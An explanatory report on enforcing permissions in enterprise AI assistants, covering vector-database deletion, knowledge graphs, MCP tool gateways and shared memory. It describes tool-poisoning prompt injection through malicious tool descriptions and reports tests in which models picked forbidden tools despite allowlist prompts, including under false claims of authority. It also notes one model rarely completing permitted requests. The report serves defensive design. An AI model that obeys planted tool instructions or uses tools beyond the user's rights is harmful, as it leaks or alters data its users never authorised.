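A company may delete a document altogether, for example because a former employee has asked it to erase personal data. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) examines what then happens to the document's embeddings in a vector database. Many of these databases use a type of index called HNSW, which links each embedding to its nearest neighbors. Removing an embedding would disrupt these links, so the software typically marks it as deleted, which keeps it out of search results but leaves it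 on disk.

The researchers loaded 5,000 Wikipedia records into each of three systems and deleted 500. They recovered all 500 deleted embeddings almost unchanged by reading ChromaDB's index file directly. The FAISS index they used has no delete function. They couldn't extract embeddings from Weaviate's files, but its storage grew after the deletion.

A program called Vec2Text can reconstruct part of the text behind an embedding. From the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies of living people, it recovered 25.5 per cent of personal names and 46.4 per cent of locations. On 1,000 invented patient records, it recovered about half of the surnames and 28 per cent of the diagnoses, but no dates of birth. It recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until the researchers trained it further on medical text, and even then the results were partial.

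This attack requires access to the database's files, which an administrator or someone with a stolen backup might have. Mara can't carry it out by asking the assistant questions, and the deleted text doesn't enter her context. An entitlement check on the search can't prevent the attack, since the attacker doesn't use the search.

Rebuilding the index removes deleted embeddings from the current files but not from older backups. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings when the company deletes a record, then destroying the key. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, and Vec2Text recovered nothing afterwards. But a backup made before the deletion still contains the unencrypted embeddings, so the company also has to limit how long it keeps backups.

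Deleting a record can also leave a trace in search results. In *Ghost Echoes*, Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (2026) tested ChromaDB by comparing the deletion of a chosen record with the deletion of another from the same cluster. Deleting the chosen record shifted later results more in 53 of 54 comparisons. With only five queries, they could detect the effect with 61 per cent accuracy. This gives an outsider a weak hint about a deleted record, which is much less serious than recovering its text.

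### From a permitted passage to a forbidden one

Knowledge graphs lose permissions in another way. Software builds a graph by picking out the names in each document and storing each name once, with links to every passage that mentions it. The passages keep their access labels, but a name such as Omar has none, because it appears in both public announcements and confidential records. Thornton traces the leaks in systems that combine search with a graph to these missing labels.

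Every leak in Thornton's tests took two steps, from a permitted passage to a name and from that name to a forbidden passage. Search alone, filtered by tenant, leaked nothing. The table shows what happened when the system also followed links, and how much material remained once it checked permissions on everything the links led to.

| Collection | Questions that leaked without the check | Forbidden items per question without the check | Items in the context, without and with the check |
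|---|---|---|---|
| Invented company, four tenants | 334 of 350 | 16.0 | 110 and 56 |
| Enron emails, five departments | 139 of 200 | 7.1 | 45 and 25 |
| Annual reports, four industries | 17 of 200 | 0.4 | 39 and 22 |

The invented company had the most links between tenants, so its rate of 95 per cent is a poor guide to other companies. Thornton also counted anything from another tenant as a leak, even if it wasn't secret, so the figures show how often links cross a boundary between tenants, not how often they reveal a secret. About 92 per cent of the Enron emails had a "public" label, and the annual reports are public documents.

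The leaks didn't need an attacker. Thornton had put shared names, such as those of suppliers and employees, in the invented company's documents. But in about half of the leaking questions, the first link went through something else, such as a date or a sum of money that the software had treated as a name, so removing a few well-known names from the graph wouldn't solve the problem.

For a user *u* and an item *v*, the check admits *v* only if

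tenant(*v*) = tenant(*u*) and sensitivity(*v*) ≤ clearance(*u*)

The check added less than a millisecond. It also removes every name from the context, because names belong to no tenant, and Thornton accepts the criticism that this amounts to switching off links through names. The tested version is less drastic because it follows all the links first and then checks what it found, so permitted passages reached through a name can stay. A version that stopped at the first item to fail the check would never follow a link past a name.

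Thornton suggests a more precise but untested design in which each name has a list of the tenants whose documents mention it. The system could follow links through names whose lists include the user's tenant, and check permissions again at each passage. A name's entry in the context also includes its relations to other names. An entry that connects Omar to a disciplinary hearing reveals that connection even if the system withholds the record of the hearing. Each relation should therefore have the same permissions as the document it came from.

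### When the permissions are too broad

A permission check can also work correctly and still let Mara see something nobody meant her to see. Suppose a payroll officer shared a spreadsheet of last year's leave payments with the whole company because that was quicker than listing six people. Nobody noticed, since hardly anyone knew where the file was. When Mara asks about leave pay, the assistant finds the spreadsheet at once. The index has the right label, and a live check confirms that she may open the file.

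Oversharing occurs when the permissions themselves are broader than anyone intended. Assistants such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a user's emails and files, expose the problem because people no longer need to know where a file is to find it. Faster syncing won't help, so the company has to correct the permissions in SharePoint or keep sensitive material away from the assistant.

Microsoft's software can do the latter. An employee or administrator puts a sensitivity label such as "confidential" on a file or email, and a data loss prevention policy stops Copilot from processing anything with that label. This limits what Copilot may read for any user, without changing what Mara may read herself. According to a Microsoft notice, when a policy excludes something, the user sees a message that an organizational policy restricted access to some content. Mara then knows that the answer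 may be incomplete and can look for the file herself.

Such a policy works only if administrators set it up. *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) warns that AI can expose information when companies don't use the available restrictions.

### The Copilot email fault

In early 2026, the policy failed even for companies that had set it up. Customers first reported on 21 January that Copilot Chat was using emails labeled confidential, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. In a 3 February advisory, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labeled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared unaffected.

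A data loss prevention policy failed to keep confidential emails from Microsoft 365 Copilot, but the users were entitled to read those emails. Microsoft's statement, which The Stack published in *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, refers to emails that users had written themselves and kept in their own folders. Windows Report wrote in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* that the assistant had read emails "without proper authorization", which was true of Copilot but not of the person using it. England's National Health Service, whose support site carried a notice about the fault, similarly told the BBC that the emails would have stayed with their creators and that no patient information had been exposed, TahawulTech reports.

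The labels were correct, but the policy didn't cover every route by which an email could reach the model. This violated complete mediation, the principle that every access needs a check.

TechRadar notes in *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* that the affected folders presumably held whole threads, including incoming messages from other people. The user had already received those messages, so reading a summary of them disclosed nothing new. But if she pasted the summary into an email to a supplier, confidential text could leave the company without the label meant to protect it.

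## How are tools checked before the model sees them and before they run?

A file or an email adds text to the context when the orchestrator loads it. A tool adds its description at discovery and its result after invocation. Checking entitlements only at discovery leaves the tool itself unprotected, but if the check happens only at invocation, the model still sees descriptions of tools the user has no right to use.

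### Listing and calling

Mara's assistant gets its payroll tools from an MCP server. To find out what the server offers, the orchestrator sends it a `tools/list` message. The reply describes each tool in a form like this:

```
{
  "name": "read_payslip",
  "description": "Returns one month's payslip for an employee",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "employee_id": { "type": "string" },
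      "month": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["employee_id", "month"]
  }
}
```

To get Mara's November payslip, the model outputs the tool's name and the arguments, and the orchestrator sends them to the server in a `tools/call` message:

```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_payslip",
    "arguments": { "employee_id": "4417", "month": "2026-11" }
  }
}
```

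With a check on each message, the exchange works like this:

1. The orchestrator sends `tools/list` with a token that identifies Mara.
2. The server, or a gateway in front of it, looks up her rights and leaves out the tools she may not use. This is the discovery check.
3. The orchestrator puts the remaining descriptions into the context, and the model chooses a tool.
4. The orchestrator sends `tools/call`, again with the token.
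5. The server or gateway decides whether Mara may make this particular call. This is the invocation check, and the tool runs only if the call passes.
6. The orchestrator adds the payslip to the context.

Until this year, an MCP server could also give different tool lists to different connections. The July revision ended this, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so a server that tailors its list now has to use the authorization on each request. The protocol requires servers to implement access controls but doesn't require them to tailor the list, so a server that checks every call may still send everyone the same one. A company that connects an outside server therefore needs to find out whether it filters the list, checks each call, or does both.

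### Why each check needs the other

If the payroll server only filters its tool list, `edit_salary` doesn't appear in Mara's context, but the server will still run it for anyone who sends its name. The name could reach the model through a help page in the HR files or a prompt injection, or the model could guess it after seeing a tool called `read_salary`.

The list can also be out of date. Each list comes with a period during which the orchestrator may reuse it, five minutes in the Model Context Protocol's example. If the orchestrator fetches a list for Mara's manager, Ines, at 09:58 and an administrator removes her right to approve bonuses at 10:00, the model may still see the bonus tool until 10:03. The server can send a notification that makes the orchestrator discard the list sooner, but the orchestrator may also keep using an expired list if the server is down. A check on every call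 stops Ines's assistant from using the bonus tool while it is still on the outdated list.

If a server checks permissions only when a tool is called, Mara's model still reads the description of every tool, including one that closes the accounts of staff who are about to be made redundant. The model may try a forbidden tool, be refused and have to start again. A description can also contain malicious instructions, which reach the model even if it never calls the tool.

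If the check on which tools the model sees and the check on which tools it can run are written separately, they can start to disagree as people edit them. *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* (2026) describes a gateway that avoids this by working out the caller's filtered list again when a call arrives and looking for the requested tool in it, instead of accepting the name the model supplied. The gateway treats employees, engineers and unattended jobs the same way. It replies "not found" to a request to describe a tool outside the list and "forbidden" to a call to one. The "forbidden" reply can confirm that a tool exists, unless the gateway gives the same reply to made-up names.

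### An experiment with forbidden tools in view

In *Prompts Don't Protect* (May 2026), Rohith Uppala tested a proxy that filters the tool list and, as an alternative, a prompt that names the permitted tools.

Uppala collected 507 tool descriptions based on services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack, and tagged each with a domain such as payments, analytics or identity. Every agent has a signed token that contains its role, and a policy file lists the tags each role may use. A proxy returns only the tools whose tags are allowed for the agent's role, and checks the tag again when it receives a call.

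Each of the 200 test tasks gave an agent from one domain a reason to use a tool from another. For example, an analytics agent might receive a refund request. The tasks were split evenly among four types: those that asked for the forbidden operation directly, those that only implied it, those in which the user falsely claimed special authority, and those that began with a harmless step. Without the proxy, the model could choose from 71 to 182 tools. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which it selected a forbidden one.

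| Model | No guidance | Allowlist in the prompt | Filtering proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5 | 37.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5 | 11.5 | 0 |

According to the paper's abstract, the rates of 48 to 68 per cent occurred even when models were told not to use the tools, but according to the results, those models had no guidance at all. They had no way to tell which tools were forbidden, so the first column mostly shows how often a model picks the tool that fits the request.

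In the allowlist column, the system prompt named every permitted tool and prohibited all others, yet no model complied every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst when the user falsely claimed authority, selecting a forbidden tool in 22 per cent of those tasks. Qwen did worst when the request only implied the forbidden operation, selecting a forbidden tool in 58 per cent of those tasks. Without the allowlist, it did so in 52 per cent, or three fewer tasks out of 50.

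The proxy's zero follows from its design, since a model can't select a tool that isn't in its list, so running 200 tasks adds little evidence. The result depends on correct tags, because a refund tool mistakenly tagged "analytics" would reach every analytics agent. The main tests recorded only which tool the model selected, so they don't show how well the proxy's second check blocks a call to a tool hidden from the model.

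The proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to filter, mostly because of a database query, and 4.4 milliseconds or less in 99 per cent of requests. Uppala measured this on a single machine, so a busy company network would add to these times. Uppala also estimates that an allowlist for 500 tools would take up about 25,000 tokens in every request.

### When the model may decline

In the main runs, the model had to select a tool for every task, so it couldn't refuse or ask a question. It could avoid a violation only by choosing a permitted tool that didn't fit the request. Two of the three models date from 2024 and are small enough to run on a single graphics card. The third, Claude Haiku 4.5, belongs to Anthropic's line of smaller models and has a newer successor. The error rates are therefore weak evidence of how the leading models of late 2026 would behave if they could decline.

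Uppala ran a second test in which the models could choose not to call a tool. It used 140 ordinary requests that the agent was authorized to carry out and 100 that none of its permitted tools could satisfy. All results are given as percentages.

| Model | Authorized requests completed, no guidance | Completed, allowlist | Completed, proxy | Impossible requests with no tool call, allowlist | No tool call, proxy |
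|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.3 | 60.7 | 48.6 | 35 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.6 | 77.9 | 82.1 | 13 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.4 | 19.3 | 18.6 | 99 | 99 |

With only the allowlist, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool for 99 per cent of the impossible requests. That looks far better than its 11.5 per cent violation rate in the main test, although the requests were different. But it also completed fewer than one in five of the authorized requests, so the 99 per cent may partly reflect a general tendency not to call tools.

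The proxy didn't block any authorized call, but Qwen completed about 17 fewer of the 140 authorized requests with the proxy than with the allowlist. Llama completed about six more. Uppala attributes such differences to the change in which tools the models could see. A company that introduces filtering should therefore retest ordinary requests, even if the filter works correctly.

Even with the proxy in place, Llama called a tool for 71 per cent of the impossible requests. It could see only permitted tools, so these calls broke no access rule, but none of the tools could do what the user wanted. If Mara asks the assistant to correct her salary and it has no tool for that, a model like this might file a leave application instead.

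Uppala excludes three threats from the proxy's protection: theft of the key that signs the agents' tokens, malicious descriptions in the tool registry, and an agent handing its task to a second agent with broader permissions. The proxy is also limited because it looks up the agent's role rather than the user's. An HR assistant would get the same tools whether Mara or the HR director was using it, unless the token also named the user and the proxy applied that person's rights.

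### A rule for Mara's payslip

Commercial gateways can apply the user's rights. For example, Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), sits between agents and their tools. Customers can attach access policies written in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules. This feature became generally available on 3 March, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

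The following rule lets employees read their own payslips. It adapts a role rule from AWS's *Common policy patterns*:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payroll___read_payslip",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:bedrock-agentcore:eu-west-1:123456789012:gateway/hr"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "employee" &&
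  principal.hasTag("employee_id") &&
  context.input.employee_id == principal.getTag("employee_id")
};
```

The `principal` is a user who has logged in through OAuth, the `action` is the payslip tool on the payroll server, and the `resource` is the company's HR gateway. The user's tags come from her signed token, so the model can't change them. The model writes `context.input`, which holds the arguments of the call. The last condition compares the tags with the arguments, so the call runs only if the model supplied Mara's own employee number.

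| Request | Does the tool appear in the list? | Does the call run? |
|---|---|---|
| Mara asks for her own payslip | Yes | Yes |
| Mara asks for her colleague Omar's payslip | Yes | No |
| A contractor without the employee role asks for a payslip | No | No |
| Mara asks for a salary change, which no policy permits | No | No |

The gateway has no arguments to compare when it prepares the list. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* explains that the gateway lists a tool if any call to it could be allowed. Mara is allowed to request her own payslip, so the tool appears in her list. The contractor fails the role condition whatever the arguments are, so the gateway hides the tool from them. If Mara's assistant requests Omar's payslip, the gateway returns an error stating that no policy allowed the call. The orchestrator can pass that error to the model, which can explain the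 refusal instead of trying again.

The gateway blocks any call that no policy permits, and a `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. If the payslip tool starts returning the wrong records, an administrator can add one `forbid` rule to switch it off for everyone without editing the other policies.

Cedar also allows software to analyze rules mathematically before anyone uses them. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that requires a customer to be in two tiers at once and so never permits anything. The analysis detects such contradictions, as well as rules that permit everything, and the gateway rejects both. It can't detect a consistent rule that differs from what the company meant. If someone leaves out the employee-number condition, the rule is still valid, and every employee can read every payslip. This matters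 particularly when administrators describe a rule in ordinary language and have a model write the Cedar code, which AWS offers as an option.

The policies also leave some injection points unchecked because they apply only to tools. An MCP server can also offer resources, such as files for the model to read, and ready-made prompts. AWS states that the gateway always allows requests for these, whatever the policies contain. If the HR department published payslips as resources, Mara's rule wouldn't protect them. The payroll server would have to check those requests itself, or the company could write an interceptor, custom code that AWS lets customers run before a request reaches its target. None of this helps if the orchestrator has a second connection to payroll that bypasses the gateway.

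Some systems need only a fixed list of allowed tools. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts MCP, GitHub's agentic workflows use a gateway allowlist to decide which tools an agent can see. The MCP server in that design is read-only, and a separate job with its own permissions makes any changes.

### Tools loaded on demand

Tool descriptions take up a lot of context. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* gives the example of five connected services whose descriptions use about 55,000 tokens before the model does any work, and reports that models choose tools less accurately once there are more than 30 to 50. Many orchestrators therefore let the model search a catalog and load a few descriptions when it needs them. The entitlement check then has to move to the search, because that is when the model discovers tools.

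In Anthropic's version, the orchestrator still sends the full catalog with every request and marks the tools to defer until a search finds them. The search runs on Anthropic's servers and returns five matches by default, but the model can request up to 10,000, which is also the maximum number of deferred tools, so a broad enough search could load everything the orchestrator sent. Deferring tools saves space but doesn't restrict access, so before sending the catalog, the orchestrator has to remove the tools Mara isn't allowed to use.

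Deferring a tool may not hide it from the model. According to OpenAI's *Tool search*, when a developer defers an individual function, the model still sees its name and description from the start, and only the details of its arguments load later. If the developer groups functions under a common heading, the model at first sees only the heading. OpenAI also offers a version in which the application runs the search, and recommends it when the available tools depend on the customer or project. The application can then check entitlements during the search.

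AWS's *Apply fine-grained access control with Bedrock AgentCore Gateway interceptors* shows how customers can use an interceptor to filter both ordinary tool lists and search results. The sample code removes forbidden tools after the search, so, like a post-filter on documents, it can leave Mara's model with too few results. The article also describes customers who need permissions applied before the search. They also need filtered lists not to be cached, because permissions can change at any time.

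In both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, a tool loaded by a search stays available for the model to call later in the conversation. A description loaded in the morning may therefore still be there after Mara loses the right to use the tool at noon. OpenAI lets the application delete the tool from the earlier search result, but this makes later requests slower and more expensive because they no longer match the model's cache. Anthropic rejects a request whose history refers to a tool with no definition, so deleting the tool from the catalog isn't enough. Until the tool is removed from the conversation, the invocation check still has to block calls to it.

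### Reviewing the descriptions themselves

An entitlement check determines whether Mara may use a tool but doesn't examine the contents of the tool's description. Suppose the company connects an outside calendar service that every employee may use. If an attacker gains control of the service and adds instructions to a tool's description, the discovery check passes the description to everyone's assistant. Security researchers call this attack tool poisoning.

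*MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defenses for MCP, describes attacks in which a malicious tool description changes the model's plan even though the tool never runs. For instance, the calendar tool's description might influence how the model uses the payroll and email tools. Mara has the right to use both, so every resulting call could pass its entitlement check.

*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarizes MCPTox, a large test of this problem with 1,348 malicious cases built from 45 real MCP servers and 353 real tools. The 20 agent setups tested generally failed, and more capable models were often easier to exploit, perhaps because they follow instructions more faithfully. Switching agent frameworks is unlikely to help by itself. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) compared several and found that all of them passed tool descriptions to the model without scanning them.

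Reviewing a server once, before connecting it, isn't enough either. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that pass a security review and later replace their harmless descriptions with malicious ones. It reports that current MCP applications don't alert users to the change. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) adds that an application that accepts a server typically accepts all its tools, including any added later. Of the usual security measures, a web certificate shows that the application reached the right address and OAuth determines what the user may do at the server, but neither shows that the company approved the server as a source of tools.

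*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* recommends storing a hash of each approved description, which is a short code computed from the text that changes if the text does. For the calendar service, a review based on this could work as follows:

1. A reviewer reads the tool's name, description and argument descriptions, all of which can reach the model.
2. The gateway stores a hash of the approved text.
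3. Each time the server sends its list, the gateway computes the hashes again and withholds any tool whose hash is new or different.
4. A reviewer reads the new text and decides whether to approve it.

The gateway should store each hash with an identifier that the company assigns to the server. Two servers can both offer a tool called `search`, and Model Context Protocol warns against telling servers apart by the names they give themselves, because those names may also be the same.

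Under this procedure, even a corrected spelling mistake takes a tool offline until someone approves the change. A company might accept that for a payroll tool but find it tiresome for a calendar tool. Automatic scanners such as MCP-Scan can reduce the work by looking for suspicious text before a reviewer sees it. They can't settle every case, because a legitimate tool description may also contain instructions, such as "look up the employee's number before requesting a payslip".

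A matching hash shows only that the description is unchanged. *MCP-38* also lists attacks in which the server's operator alters the program behind a tool without changing its description. The calendar tool would still pass the review and both entitlement checks after such a change, and the first sign of trouble might be the result it returns.

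## How is memory checked when it is saved and when it is recalled?

A tool's result normally reaches only the conversation where the tool ran. If the assistant saves part of it as a memory, that part can enter later conversations with different people. The application therefore needs a check both when it saves a memory and when it recalls one.

Memory is harder to protect than documents. A document's owner chooses who can read it, and the search index can copy those permissions. But the application writes memories, often by having a model condense a long exchange into one sentence, and nobody specifies who can read them. The sentence "Mara is expecting a child" doesn't show whether she told the assistant in private or announced it to her whole team.

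Many products keep a separate memory for each user or label each note with the user's name. As Liu points out, the name doesn't show whether Mara said something in private or in a group. Keeping a separate memory for each conversation prevents leaks between them, but then the assistant can't remind her in private of what the team agreed that morning.

### The audience rule

Liu's system records who was present when it learned something. It is a personal agent that works for one owner and also talks to other people on the owner's behalf. Suppose Mara is the owner, and the agent handles her messages with Alice and Bob, who will share her work while she is on leave. A memory *m* may enter the context only if

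V(*C*) ⊆ Aud(*m*)

Here *C* is the current turn of a conversation, V(*C*) is the set of people and agents who can see it, and Aud(*m*) is the audience recorded with memory *m*. Everyone who can see the conversation now must belong to the memory's original audience. The owner belongs to every audience.

| Memory | Recorded audience | Mara alone | Mara and Alice | Mara and Bob | All three | Viewers unknown |
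|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara may not return after her leave | Mara | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Alice has applied for a promotion | Mara, Alice | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bob wants Fridays off | Mara, Bob | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| The handover is on Tuesday | Mara, Alice, Bob | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The office opens at eight | Everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agent admits a memory *m* only if every current viewer is in Aud(*m*), so nobody receives a memory recorded for an audience that excluded them. Liu calls this one-way confinement. The agent can recall the handover date from the group chat in Bob's private chat, but it can't recall his wish for Fridays off in the group chat.

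The same rule lets the agent remember things across channels. If a smaller conversation *C*₁ includes only people who are also in *C*₂, then

V(*C*₁) ⊆ V(*C*₂) ⊆ Aud(*m*)

Anything the agent may use in the larger conversation is therefore also available in the smaller one. The rule compares the people in each conversation regardless of channel, so Bob can ask by text message about a date the group set by email.

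Saving a memory again can't widen its audience either. If the agent uses the promotion note in a chat with Alice and then saves a new note from that chat, the new note's audience is still Mara and Alice.

When the channel's membership information is missing or contradictory, the agent treats V(*C*) as everyone, including strangers, so only public memories pass. It also doesn't save anything from a conversation whose audience it can't determine.

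### What the tests add

Liu ran 79 invented scenarios in which people tried to get facts from other conversations, membership data conflicted, or someone planted a note. No forbidden fact entered the context, and every permitted fact remained available. In the 16 scenarios that called for the fallback, the system used only public memories.

Liu acknowledges that the zero follows from the rule, since code compares the two sets before it calls the model. The scenarios could still have exposed a mistake in the code, but they didn't cover all of it. Liu only inspected how the system reads its knowledge graph and didn't place test facts there.

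*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* tests an extended version of the rule on 10,000 generated conversation histories. None of the 200,000 contexts that its two main designs assembled contained a forbidden memory, but 82 per cent of contexts did when the search ignored audiences.

The check also made the search better at finding permitted memories. On average, 97 per cent of the relevant permitted memories appeared in the top five results, against 67 per cent without the check and 74 per cent with a separate memory for each session. Without the check, similar facts about other people took up places in the results. Filtering the top 20 results after the search did equally well, because the histories contained at most eight of these similar facts per question. On three existing datasets without competing facts from other audiences, all the methods performed the same, so the gain depends on how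 many such facts the memory contains.

### What the rule gets wrong

Suppose Mara tells Alice and Bob separately that she is expecting a child. The agent now has two memories, one for Mara and Alice and one for Mara and Bob. Neither audience includes all three people, so the agent can't mention the pregnancy in a group with all of them, although they all know. Liu accepts this overblocking. To avoid it, the software would have to judge whether two memories state the same fact, and a wrong judgment could cause a leak.

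The rule depends on knowing who is present. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* includes a small study of faulty identity data, such as a missing or forged identity. A system that carried on despite the faults exposed forbidden memories in 11 of 13 cases. Three cautious policies exposed none, but until the system had resolved the identities, they withheld between 11 and 27 of 43 memories that people had a right to see.

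The rule also does not guarantee a memory's integrity, that is, whether it is true or safe to act on. If Bob gives the group a wrong date, the agent can repeat it to everyone who was there. The same applies to instructions that someone plants in a memory.

People who were present when information was shared did not necessarily have a right to it. If a colleague's leave payments reach the group by mistake, the agent may save them with the whole group as their audience, and the rule then allows it to repeat them to the group. For a memory that came from a document, the application should also check whether every viewer may read that document.

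### Permissions from a graph

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases access on configured permissions instead of attendance. Its capability graphs link users, agents and resources, and the links can change over time. Each user has a private store, and a shared store holds memories available to several users, with a record of where each memory came from.

The two approaches suit different situations:

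| Situation | Audience rule | Permission graph |
|---|---|---|
| A new HR officer takes over a case | The officer can't use earlier memories without a specific grant | An administrator can add the necessary links |
| Ines leaves the HR project | She remains in old audiences until the software removes her | She loses access when an administrator removes her links |
| Mara confides in her assistant | The memory is hers alone | The result depends on which store receives the memory |
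| An administrator adds a wrong link | No effect | The link can expose everything it leads to |

According to Liu, the systems differ in two other ways. *Collaborative Memory* accepts its graph as correct, while Liu's system reads the participants from the channel and withholds private memories if it is unclear who they are. *Collaborative Memory* also redacts parts of memories, while Liu's system admits or excludes each memory whole. A company could require both tests for payroll matters, so that a memory needs the right audience and current permission for its sources.

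*Who Remembers What?* (2026) compares nine earlier memory systems. Seven have fixed sharing rules, and two, including *Collaborative Memory*, follow a policy. The paper proposes a system that learns who should receive each memory. Learning who would find a memory useful doesn't establish who may read it, so a company would still need to check the recipients' entitlements.

### Who may write, and what the record contains

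Every check at recall relies on what the application recorded when it saved the memory, so the application first needs to record the correct owner. Zep, a company that provides memory for agents, advises applications in its *Memory security best practices* to take the user's identifier from the login, as they should for tool calls. It also recommends giving the model a few specific write operations instead of full control of the memory service.

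Each memory record needs to include where it came from. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* stores the participants, channel, sources and time with each item. Code creates the identifiers for sources and audiences, and the model can't write or change them.

*AIM* (2026) instead has a model label each memory as private or shareable based on its content, and code then enforces the label at recall. People don't have to label their memories by hand, but if the model marks Mara's pregnancy as shareable, the code will enforce the wrong label at every recall.

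Labels on a text also have to carry over to whatever the software derives from it. When an application adds a text to Zep's knowledge graph with labels such as its source and review status, Zep copies them onto the resulting facts and summaries, but it doesn't do this for labels on ordinary conversation messages. A company that relies on source labels therefore has to add conversations to the graph as labeled texts rather than as ordinary messages.

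A check that blocks duplicate notes from being saved can also block corrections. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, their own memory service for groups of agents. It rejects notes that closely resemble existing ones, so if "Mara's leave starts in May" is already saved, it may reject the correction "Mara's leave starts in June" as a duplicate. In a test with pairs of conflicting facts, MemClaw rejected 206 of 400 notes, partly because the test texts were so alike. In all 90 pairs where it accepted both notes, it marked the older one as outdated.

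### When a summary hides its source

A memory's source also affects what the assistant may do with it. If Mara says she has moved to Seattle, the assistant may update her address, but it should ask her first if the information comes from an outside email. A summary can reduce both cases to "Mara lives in Seattle", and the assistant can then no longer tell which source the memory came from.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, call this authority collapse. They built 350 pairs of conversations that contain the same claim but differ in whether the user made or approved it. They tested seven ways of writing memories, most modeled on widely used systems, each with seven models.

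In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some claims that the user had never approved appeared as if they could be acted on. The remaining combination avoided this only because it saved none of those claims. On average, 17.8 per cent of the unapproved claims wrongly appeared usable, 8.2 per cent kept the limits on their use, and the rest were missing from memory.

Zhan and colleagues measured the consequences by giving models memories without their sources, then a task that depended on those memories. On average, the models carried out the forbidden action in 50.3 per cent of cases. The rate was 16.9 per cent when one complete system wrote and recalled its own memories, rather than being given memories already missing their sources.

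The rate fell to zero when the system saved a label with each memory. A program identified the message that best supported the memory, and code then set the label according to whether that message came from the user, the assistant or a tool. The share of legitimate tasks completed barely changed, from 39.7 to 40.0 per cent. Telling the model to preserve the source also helped, but less reliably. When the model had to keep the claim, this instruction reduced the share of claims that gained authority from 55.8 to 9.9 per cent.

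The audience label is separate from the authority label. Mara may be entitled to read an outside email's claim about her address, but that doesn't justify changing her payroll record. Zep advises applications to treat memory as evidence, never as permission, and to take sensitive values from the system that officially holds them. Bank details for a salary payment, for example, should come from payroll.

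### Who may read a derived memory

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* allows four treatments when software makes a new memory out of old ones:

- It can keep the sources apart and write one memory for each audience.
- If the result can't be divided, only people in every source's audience may see it. A summary that combines the handover date with Alice's promotion is for Mara and Alice. If it also includes Bob's wish for Fridays off, only Mara remains.
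- An authenticated decision can grant one further audience access to one particular item.
- If the sources are incomplete, the software doesn't create the memory, or it keeps the memory out of use.

Grants are deliberately narrow. Suppose Mara lets the agent discuss Alice's promotion with Bob. The note about it now has two audiences, Mara with Alice and Mara with Bob. The agent still can't mention the promotion in a group with all three, because neither audience includes all of them. The grant also doesn't cover summaries of the note, since a summary might still exist after the grant ends.

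In eight matched test cases, restricting each derived memory to the audience shared by all its sources kept every memory available to someone, while withholding all mixed memories left none available.

*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same overlap for agents that share a memory during a task. If no agent may read all the sources, only the agent that wrote the memory can read it. But if none of the sources has a recorded list of readers, every agent in the task can read the memory. A company with unlabeled payroll files should instead deny access when no readers are recorded.

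### Taking access back

A derived memory can remain after the permission for its source ends. Suppose the assistant saves a note from the staffing plan, uses it in a weekly summary and later condenses several weeks of summaries into one paragraph. When Ines withdraws access to the plan, the note, the summary and the paragraph may all still contain parts of it.

In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, the software admits an item only while all its direct and indirect sources are still valid. Withdrawing the source note therefore also blocks the weekly summary and the later paragraph. The software cancels a grant by deleting its record, and removes a person by deleting them from every stored audience. Each change applies from the next model call, but the paper doesn't test these procedures.

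When someone revokes a source, MAP-Graph marks the memories derived from it instead of deleting them, so an investigator can still trace what happened. Its permission check covers only a memory's own list of readers and its direct sources, so the weekly summary may become unreadable while the later paragraph still passes. The system does follow the full ancestry when it ranks memories and decides whether an agent may act, so the paragraph would rank lower and might not support an action, but the model may already have read it by then.

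Tracing every source requires accurate records. In MemClaw, Margalit and colleagues built 50 chains of four notes, each derived from the one before. The service reconstructed all 50 chains and identified the correct writer at every step, taking about 0.3 seconds per step. An operator can use such a record to find what a withdrawn note has affected.

### Checking every way to read

Memory services usually offer at least two ways to read stored items, such as searching by meaning and fetching a single item by its identifier. Margalit and colleagues found that fetching by identifier skipped part of the access check in MemClaw.

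MemClaw divides each tenant's agents into fleets. An agent at trust level 1 should not read other fleets' memories, while an agent at level 2 may. When an agent fetched a memory by its identifier, MemClaw identified the agent but checked only whether the memory belonged to the same tenant. A level 1 agent could therefore read another fleet's memory if it had the identifier. For example, a company's warehouse assistant could fetch a note that belonged to HR.

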